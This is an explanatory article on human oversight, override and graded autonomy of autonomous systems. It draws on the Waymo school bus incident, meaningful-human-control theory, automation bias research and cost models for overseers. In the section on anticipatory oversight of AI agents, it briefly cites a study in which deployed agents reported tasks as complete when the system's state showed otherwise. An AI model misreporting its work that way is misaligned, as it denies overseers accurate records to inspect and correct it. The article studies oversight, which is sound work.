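# Graded autonomy and human override in autonomous systems

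## What oversight and override of an autonomous system involve

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some period without a person directing each one. Examples include robotaxis, aircraft autopilots, some weapons and many software agents. Operators commonly rely on human oversight to keep these systems safe, meaning that someone is assigned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. An override is an intervention that stops, changes or replaces what the system is doing or is about to do.

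In one example, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026 to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way also stopped, as Texas law requires. The car then sent a human agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other cars also passed the bus, and there was no crash. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. A month before the incident, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026 the US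 road safety regulator opened a further query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The car had correctly stopped before anyone helped it, and it would have complied with the law if it had stayed there until the bus pulled away. A system's fallback is what it does by itself when it cannot continue and no human help arrives. For a robotaxi, this usually means stopping somewhere safe.

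### Oversight and control

The agent in Michigan was giving remote assistance, which means advising the car from a distance rather than steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the arrangement. The agent sees live feeds from the car's cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car detects. A typical question is which lane an odd arrangement of cones closes at a construction site. The agent can answer or, in harder cases, propose a path, and the car's software weighs the input against its other information.

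Whether this counts as oversight depends on the definition. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when the risk calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this definition, the agent was hardly an overseer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests that the car initiates, and the software can use or reject the answer. If a car misreads a bus with full confidence, it does not send a request, and no agent reviews the situation.

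Oversight also differs from control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses a definition of control from research on company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Control works before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight, in the paper's usage, often means detecting failures, correcting them and giving people reasons to avoid more. Oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control. For example, an alert from an anomaly detector can't prevent harm unless the person who receives it can change the system's behaviour. Control can also exist without anyone watching. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for human supervision, so engineers set its limits in advance.

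Gaube and colleagues count intervention as part of oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood would class much of it as control. The difference matters little here, because on either account a person who watches without being able to change anything cannot prevent harm in the moment. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that create an illusion of human control by giving people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it. Oversight is nominal when it exists in a job description or procedure but does not change what the system does when it errs.

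### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers, lawyers and soldiers often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they do not always mean the same thing by these terms. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing the two roles by what the person's action causes. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without that person's contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the system produces its output by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it, a role they compare to a switch.

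A person is in the loop when a system needs their approval to act, and on the loop when it acts unless they intervene. A program that waits for approval before sending a payment has a person in the loop, and one that allows ten seconds for a veto has a person on the loop. If that person fell asleep, only the second program would send the payment. Baum and Laux argue that the human role differs in kind between the two arrangements, although common scales of automation put them on adjacent levels, as if the veto window merely gave the machine a little more authority.

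One person can be both in the loop and on the loop. In one example, a car needs the driver's confirmation for every lane change (in the loop) but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects (on the loop). The same car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it, so the driver can influence that braking only beforehand, by adjusting its sensitivity. People can also correct a system afterwards by reviewing logs and changing how it will behave next time, though this doesn't change the decision already made.

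When a system cannot proceed without a person's sign-off, that person is a gate, even if signing has become routine. If the system needs no sign-off, a person who watches and chooses not to intervene has no causal effect on that particular output. Watching still has a purpose, because the person would have intervened if the output had been bad.

Baum and Laux argue that having a person in the loop is not necessarily the safer arrangement. Someone who clicks "approve" on every request without exercising judgement is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. They reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially, though they concede that there is no settled threshold for "substantially". They also define oversight as an on-the-loop role, which sounds odd when applied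 to a reviewer who reads each request properly and refuses the bad ones. They answer that such a reviewer holds two roles, running the process and checking it, and that combining them creates a conflict that designers have to manage.

The agent in Michigan doesn't fit neatly into either role. Waymo says the car keeps using its own information while it waits for the agent's reply and often resolves the situation without one, so the reply isn't a gate that the car must pass before acting. The reply can change what the car does, as a switch can, but the agent can intervene only when the car requests help.

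### The intervention chain

For a human override to prevent harm, a whole sequence of events has to succeed:

1. Something goes wrong, or is about to.
2. The problem becomes visible to the person, through a window, a camera feed, an alarm or a log.
3. The person notices it.
4. The person understands what it means.
5. The person decides what to do.
6. The person acts.
7. The command arrives at the system.
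8. The system changes course before harm occurs.

An override fails if any step in the chain fails, so it can be unreliable even when every step is fairly reliable. If *p*₂ is the probability that the problem becomes visible, *p*₃ the probability that the person notices it once it is visible, and so on down to *p*₈, then the probability that the override works is *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*₈. If each of the seven steps succeeds 95% of the time, the override works about 70% of the time. At 99% each, it works about 93% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a good success rate on any single step is weak evidence that the override will work. Manheim and Homewood suggest a similar, shorter product as a rough measure of supervision, multiplying the share of cases it covers by the rate of detection and the rate of remedy.

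The total delay across all the steps must also be shorter than the time between the fault and the harm. Manheim and Homewood describe a speed mismatch, where harm arrives sooner than a person can understand and react. Better training does not help much if the steps take eight seconds and the car will crash in three.

In Austin, the error began with the human agent's answer. The NTSB's preliminary account leaves open whether the agent could not see the stop arms, overlooked them or misread them. Each would be a failure of a different link and would need a different remedy. The later links worked, carrying the answer across the country to the car, which acted on it, but they transmit and carry out a mistaken command as reliably as a correct one.

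Oversight can also fail after a person has intervened. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of that feedback first, and used it to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers had redesigned the interface to help them. This was a small study of one course, but its diagnosis is plausible that a better interface cannot make interventions matter if nothing links them to the system's later behaviour.

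### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Long before robotaxis, engineers were studying this kind of work as supervisory control, a term that Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped to establish. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe one or more people who set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer itself closes the control loop by measuring the state of the world through sensors, acting on any difference from the desired state, and measuring again, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Their examples include power plants and modern aircraft.

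In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Monitoring, diagnosing and intervening make up the human part of the intervention chain. The other functions matter because a supervisor who did not help plan the operation, and never learns how earlier interventions turned out, has less information to act on in an emergency.

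In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over in an emergency is so hard. She starts from designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could specify well enough to hand to a machine, including taking over when something abnormal happens.

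Automation removes the practice that operators need in order to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be proficient at manual control. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time, and is likely to be taking over when something is wrong with the process and controlling it requires more skill than usual.

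Bainbridge argues that monitoring an automated system is close to impossible for a human operator. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, she writes that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the computer is used to decide faster and take more into account than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

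Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and it reports no experiment of its own. The argument is also stronger in some settings than in others. Bainbridge acknowledges that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and that a system can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. The problem is worst where failures are rare and stopping is unsafe, as with an aircraft in flight. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge asks for a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For slower failures, the remedies are regular hands-on control or simulator practice, although a simulator cannot rehearse unforeseen faults. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automation may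 require the greatest investment in operator training, because people seldom need to intervene.

### Trust and demonstrated reliability

How closely a person watches a system depends partly on how much they trust it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator may trust an automatic controller without relying on it, for example when there is no time to engage it.

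A system's demonstrated reliability is its record on a given task under given conditions, regardless of how people feel about it. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, distrust falls short of them, and both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

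Less obviously, trust can also be miscalibrated when it barely changes despite large changes in the system's performance, or when a person trusts the whole machine though only some of its functions deserve it. A good record justifies trust only in the situations it covers. For example, a robotaxi might merge onto motorways very well but handle school buses badly, and an overseer who trusts the car equally in both situations will watch it too little near a school.

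Three practical questions follow. What makes oversight meaningful, so that the person assigned to it actually prevents harm? How do human attention, the time available and the link between person and machine limit override? How can autonomy be graded so that a system's freedom to act grows or shrinks with its demonstrated reliability?

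## The conditions that make oversight meaningful

Rules that require "effective" or "meaningful" human oversight often leave both words vague. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats them as synonyms and takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, and if the person knows about the danger and the action, can carry the action out, and wants to. The paper concludes from this that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

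### Four conditions on the overseer

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power the overseer needs depends on the task. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button. For a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the fault. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does an objection form that the organisation ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. An unattractive option, such as a button that halts an entire production line, still gives real power.

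Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do, but doesn't need perfect knowledge. A remote agent whose camera view leaves out a bus's stop arm lacks epistemic access, however attentive the agent is. A person who has all the facts can still weigh them badly because they saw the machine's output first. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the evidence that fits the score. One possible remedy is to show the machine's output only after the person has formed a view.

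Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, so the fault lies more with the job than with the worker. Severe lack of sleep, drugs and seizures also remove self-control. On this view, acting quickly does not remove it, because a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot would have injured a colleague has still made a decision.

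An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. A racist university admissions reviewer who overrides the system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly clearly lacks such intentions, but ordinary incentives are probably a more common problem than malice. A personnel manager who also checks a hiring system for unfairness may be able to correct it only by interviewing apparently weaker candidates, which conflicts with the manager's main job. If every override requires a written report, an overseer who expects to struggle to explain it may let a bad output stand.

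These conditions correspond to different parts of the intervention chain. Epistemic access covers noticing and understanding, self-control and intentions govern the decision, and causal power covers what happens after it. Some defects weaken several conditions at once. An overseer who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not have time to understand it, and if the option to override disappears within a split second, the overseer also lacks causal power.

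### Effectiveness and moral responsibility

Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible for something if they could affect it, knew enough about it and were in control of what they did. Those are the first three conditions, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The racist reviewer is fully responsible but ineffective. The person with the dead stop button is also ineffective, but cannot fairly be blamed for failing to stop the machine. Responsibility can be shared, since a company that deploys the system may also have had the power and knowledge to prevent the harm.

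The formula follows from the authors' definition of responsibility, which fits some cases poorly. Suppose an overseer turns up drunk and fails to react to an alarm. Read literally, the definition implies that the overseer is not responsible, because they lack self-control at that moment. Most people would disagree, because the overseer chose to drink before a shift. The formula still holds if we apply it to each moment separately, since the overseer was responsible in the afternoon, when they could still have stayed sober. But then a person can be to blame for a harm that they could no longer prevent when it occurred. A company therefore cannot show that its oversight works by pointing to someone who would be responsible if it failed.

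The formula is more useful for ruling out meaningful oversight than for confirming it. If nobody has the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm, oversight is nominal, even if the procedure names someone as responsible.

Another weakness is that much of the definition depends on vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". The authors say this vagueness is intentional, because overseeing an insulin pump and overseeing a spam filter require different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how effective oversight must be in a given setting.

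### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013 the British government was promising that weapons would always remain under human control, while a Ministry of Defence doctrine note described it as only a small technical step from an aircraft that reports targets to one that fires using its own sensors. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), by a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argued that control needed a definition. Its authors proposed that people must have meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three elements:

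- **Information.** The operator and planners know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- **Action.** A human operator has to do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so setting parameters could not be enough to make human control meaningful. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

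The phrase caught on, though often without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists some of the resulting interpretations: control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over each attack. These differ substantially, because a commander who chooses where and when to launch a weapon has some control over it but may have no say in which objects it then attacks.

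*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied the theory that most later work builds on. It draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, for example by keeping them indoors when they see good reason to go out and help a neighbour. Brainwashing gives someone a way of deciding that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a person and a machine together as one way of deciding, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

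Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is counterfactual. If a commander would call off an attack because there were children at the target, the system has to detect children when they are there, not report them when they aren't, and change its behaviour accordingly. Good results in familiar conditions do not show that a system meets this condition. In one of their examples, an image classifier successfully separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

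The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both parts. For example, the condition fails if a weapon's programmers know exactly where it is unreliable but assume that the military will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody has both the necessary knowledge and the necessary sense of responsibility.

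### Control without a live operator

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to watch the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, provided that the system responds to that person's reasons. They also count changes to the system's surroundings as a form of control. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, planners can give it separate lanes so that it never meets any. The engineers and officials who understood the problem can then answer for the result without having to supervise the car.

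Scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about whether this is enough. Peter Asaro and others insist that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda replies that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch, because they will then use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that current procedures give commanders that control. A general would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it could comply with the laws of war in that particular place, how likely an enemy is to be able to tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once, and may be unable to judge all this even when officially required to.

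Part of the disagreement is about what machines can do. A plan made in the morning cannot account for a school party that arrives at noon unless the system recognises the children and understands that they matter. Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about target, context and effects. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that the robots of the time could not track reasons well enough to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. Better technology could in principle settle that part of the disagreement. It would not meet Article 36's other objection, that the law of war requires human beings to make moral judgements, so even a machine with flawless results would change the nature of the law.

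The theory also leaves open which humans' reasons the system has to track. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands the weapon and can answer for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this attack is under meaningful human control, since they regard control as necessary for good conduct but not sufficient. Sterz and colleagues would reject this commander as an overseer because the commander lacks fitting intentions. Their test is better for preventing harm, while tracking and tracing are better for showing who should answer for it afterwards.

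In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says the concept of meaningful human control is meant to prevent situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, address his worry that if a system should respond to reasons that really count in favour of an action, and not just to whatever motivates its user, some of those reasons apply to everybody. For example, everybody has a reason to prevent suffering, and a system that tracks that reason is not thereby under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come with a role, as when a professor has a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them. They concede that this limits the theory to cases where someone occupies such a role.

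The main example is an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a professor. If she approved every action, she would lose the benefit of having the agent. Suppose it declines some meetings each day, always for a sensible reason, either because the slot is taken or because the topic is minor. By the end of the week, most of the refusals have fallen on students who wanted supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. A reviewer who approved each refusal as it came up could have missed the pattern.

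Baum and colleagues propose that the professor set out in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. She later inspects what it did and revises the instructions. This makes oversight possible without constant watching, but it depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported a task as complete when the system's state showed it wasn't. They conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until it can be made to follow such instructions and allow its conduct to be inspected.

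### Layers and aims of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people halt, change or override single outputs before they cause harm, as when the professor corrects one email. In the systemic layer, people review aggregate results and redesign or retrain the system, or change how people work with it. The professor who rewrites the agent's instructions is working in this layer. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties.

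In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist who corrects a wrong report works in the real-time layer. A developer who notices that accuracy has drifted over several months and retrains the model works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer may use patients' reports to demand retraining. The layers depend on each other because the radiologist can fix today's report but not the model, and needs a way to tell someone who can. The university tutors described earlier gave feedback every week but had no dependable way to do this. In Waymo's case, the agent's answer about the school bus affected one car on one morning, whereas the software recall was a systemic intervention that affected thousands of cars.

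The framework also distinguishes three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which requires an accurate picture of the situation at that moment.
- **Error detection.** A person recognises that the system is behaving badly and decides whether to override it. The errors have to be detectable, the person has to be capable of detecting them, and an intervention that works has to exist.
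- **Synergy.** A person corrects the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, ideally to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

Human oversight can serve one purpose well and another poorly. A pilot may take over smoothly when the autopilot disconnects but miss an error it makes while engaged. Stating that a system has a human overseer is therefore not much of a safety claim without also stating what the overseer is supposed to achieve.

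Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

### When oversight does more good than harm

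Overseers also make mistakes, and some of their overrides replace a good decision with a bad one. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the chance that the overseer catches and corrects a wrong decision in time, and *f* the chance that the overseer wrongly overrides a correct one. If *E* is the cost of an error and *W* the cost of a wrong override, then:

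net benefit per decision = *p* × *c* × *E* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

Suppose the system errs once in 1,000 decisions, the overseer catches half the errors, and the overseer wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions. Out of a million decisions, 1,000 are wrong and the overseer corrects 500 of them. The other 999,000 are right, and the overseer wrongly overrides 9,990 of them. That is about 20 wrong overrides for every error corrected, so oversight is worthwhile only if an error does at least about 20 times as much harm as a wrong override.

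This test is easy to pass if the error is a collision and the wrong override is a needless stop in a quiet street. It is much harder to pass if the system screens job applications, where wrongly rejecting a candidate and wrongly reinstating one may do similar harm. Even when the intervention is a stop, *W* is not always small, because stopping on a motorway is dangerous.

The break-even point moves a lot when the inputs change:

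| Error rate (*p*) | Share of errors caught (*c*) | Rate of wrong overrides (*f*) | An error must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 20 times a wrong override |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 times |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 200 times |

Catching every error would only halve the threshold, while making a tenth as many wrong overrides would cut it to a tenth. In the last row, the machine becomes ten times more reliable and the overseer stays the same. This makes the overseer harder to justify, because there are fewer errors to catch and just as many chances to override the machine wrongly. In practice *c* may also fall, since people tend to check a reliable system less.

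An overseer cannot choose *c* and *f* independently. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. Someone who steps in on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also spoil more good decisions. If an override would arrive in time and correct the error, the best policy is to intervene whenever the probability that the system is wrong exceeds *W* / (*E* + *W*). When an error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override, this threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. A good overseer in such a setting will make many wrong overrides, and a manager who punishes each one will make the oversight worse.

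Reviewing fewer decisions also helps. Suppose a filter sends 1% of the million decisions to the overseer, and these include 800 of the 1,000 errors. With the same *c* and *f*, the overseer corrects 400 errors and wrongly overrides only 92 good decisions, so oversight does more good than harm even if an error is only a quarter as harmful as a wrong override. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar method for systems that sort cases into categories. The machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the machine decides alone. Otherwise a person picks from the set, which has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. The danger is that the filter will miss some errors, such as when a robotaxi misreads a school bus with high confidence.

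All these figures are illustrative, and the formula omits salaries, delay and who bears the harm. It also leaves out what people learn from an error, which may let engineers prevent many more. Its main use is to show what an organisation would have to measure. An organisation cannot work out *c* from a log of overrides, because the log omits the errors that nobody caught. To estimate *c*, it has to plant known errors or recheck a sample of decisions with better information than the overseer had.

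The calculation also helps clarify what "sufficient" means in the four conditions. A conscientious overseer with a working stop button, a clear view and good intentions can still do more harm than good by overriding 1% of correct decisions. Arguably, this person lacks sufficient epistemic access, but nobody could tell without knowing the error rate and how much harm the mistakes do.

### Green's objection

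Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in 2022 that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that by relying on it anyway, the policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of a system by pointing to the person who checks it, and leave the system's own faults unaddressed. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a given system before relying on them to do so. He still had doubts three years later, when Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quoted him as saying that reviewers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

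Sterz and colleagues take this criticism seriously, adding that organisations often adopt such systems to improve on human experts and then, ironically, appoint the same experts to catch the system's mistakes. But Sterz and colleagues think it is premature to dismiss oversight altogether, because the evidence is mixed and people in some studies did identify automated systems' errors. They also argue that a debate about whether oversight works cannot make much progress until participants agree on what would count as working.

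That is a fair reply to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, since whether they can depends on the task, the tools and the time available. It does less to answer the charge of legitimation, because even with a clear definition, an agency can appoint a reviewer who fails to meet it and still get much of the political benefit.

Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal for AI agents has the same problem, since written instructions and regular inspections could turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. They argue that a good framework makes this pretence easier to identify, though they do not claim that it prevents it. An outsider can ask whether anybody compared the agent's record with the instructions and revised the instructions as a result. Gaube and colleagues add that it is difficult to test oversight against a legal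 requirement, because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements.

The replies therefore do not undermine Green's demand for evidence in advance, and his critics have no obvious reason to resist it. It would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. If a trial with planted errors showed that reviewers caught one in ten, the organisation could not cite them as its safeguard and would have to improve the system, narrow its use or leave it switched off.

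## Why overseers miss errors and approve by habit

Even an overseer who is able and willing to intervene can let an obvious error through. Attention declines during long periods of monitoring. People also tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. And when nearly everything a system does is fine, overseers come to approve its actions out of habit, even if they are still paying attention. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

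### Falling attention

Attention fades during uneventful monitoring, as Bainbridge argued, but it also suffers when people have other things to do. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed experiments on automation complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than the job requires. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Both experts and novices are prone to it, and simple practice does not overcome it. Designers therefore can't solve an overseer's boredom just by adding other work, because the overseer will attend to that work instead.

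Reviewing a long series of outputs is also monotonous. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was likely to make or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops recorded how participants felt about the work but did not measure how many errors they found. Faas and colleagues later followed university tutors for three months, and the tutors also disliked the repetition.

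### Automation bias

The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999, which Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

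The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Failing to act because the machine gave no prompt is an error of omission. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Following a wrong instruction is an error of commission. Students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

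The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but the students estimated each figure at only about 82%. In Lee and See's terms, they relied on the aid too much even though they trusted it too little, so excessive trust does not explain these results. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

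Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it. The aid prevented many ordinary slips and introduced a smaller number of new errors, but the new errors were the kind an overseer is there to catch.

These were students with little at stake, and few deployed systems are wrong as often as this aid. But professional pilots have done much the same. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated airline flights in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they knew of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards, they said that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

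More recent experiments with AI advice found lower rates. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Members of the American public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so 3.9% of the time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

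These results do not show that automation bias has shrunk since 1999. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas the students' 65% covers only cases in which the instructions were wrong. In both recent experiments, people also formed their own view before seeing the machine's output, which may have protected them from the bias. The experiment with cadets measured only errors of commission, so it cannot show how many problems people would miss if the AI did not flag them.

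The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. On many approval screens, accepting takes one click, while refusing means reading the request, working out what is wrong with it and telling the system what to do instead.

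### How rare errors shift the threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell good from bad from how readily they act on a suspicion. Suppose a system's wrong actions look more suspicious to the overseer, on average, than its correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some correct actions look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary. **Sensitivity**, or *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' average suspiciousness, measured in standard deviations. It depends on the overseer's knowledge and attention and on the quality of the display. The **decision threshold** is the level of suspicion at which the overseer intervenes. It depends on how often the overseer expects errors and on how much harm missed errors and needless interventions would do.

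The previous section's rule was to intervene when the probability of an error exceeds *W* / (*E* + *W*), where *E* is the cost of an error and *W* that of a wrong override. If errors are rare, that probability starts out very low, so an action has to look much more suspicious before it reaches the limit. When suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong actions, the best threshold, measured from the average correct action, is:

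threshold = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)*W* / (*pE*)]

Here *p* is the share of actions that are wrong. The first term puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. The second raises it as errors become rarer and lowers it as they become more harmful. For an overseer with a sensitivity of 2, when an error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override, the results are:

| Error rate | Errors caught | Correct actions stopped |
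|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.16% |

The overseer is equally skilled and alert in every row. In the last row, the overseer misses 83% of errors because, given the harms assumed here for misses and needless stops, a lower threshold for stopping the machine would do more harm than it prevented. The previous section's break-even table kept the overseer's catch rate fixed as the machine improved, but in this model the catch rate falls sharply.

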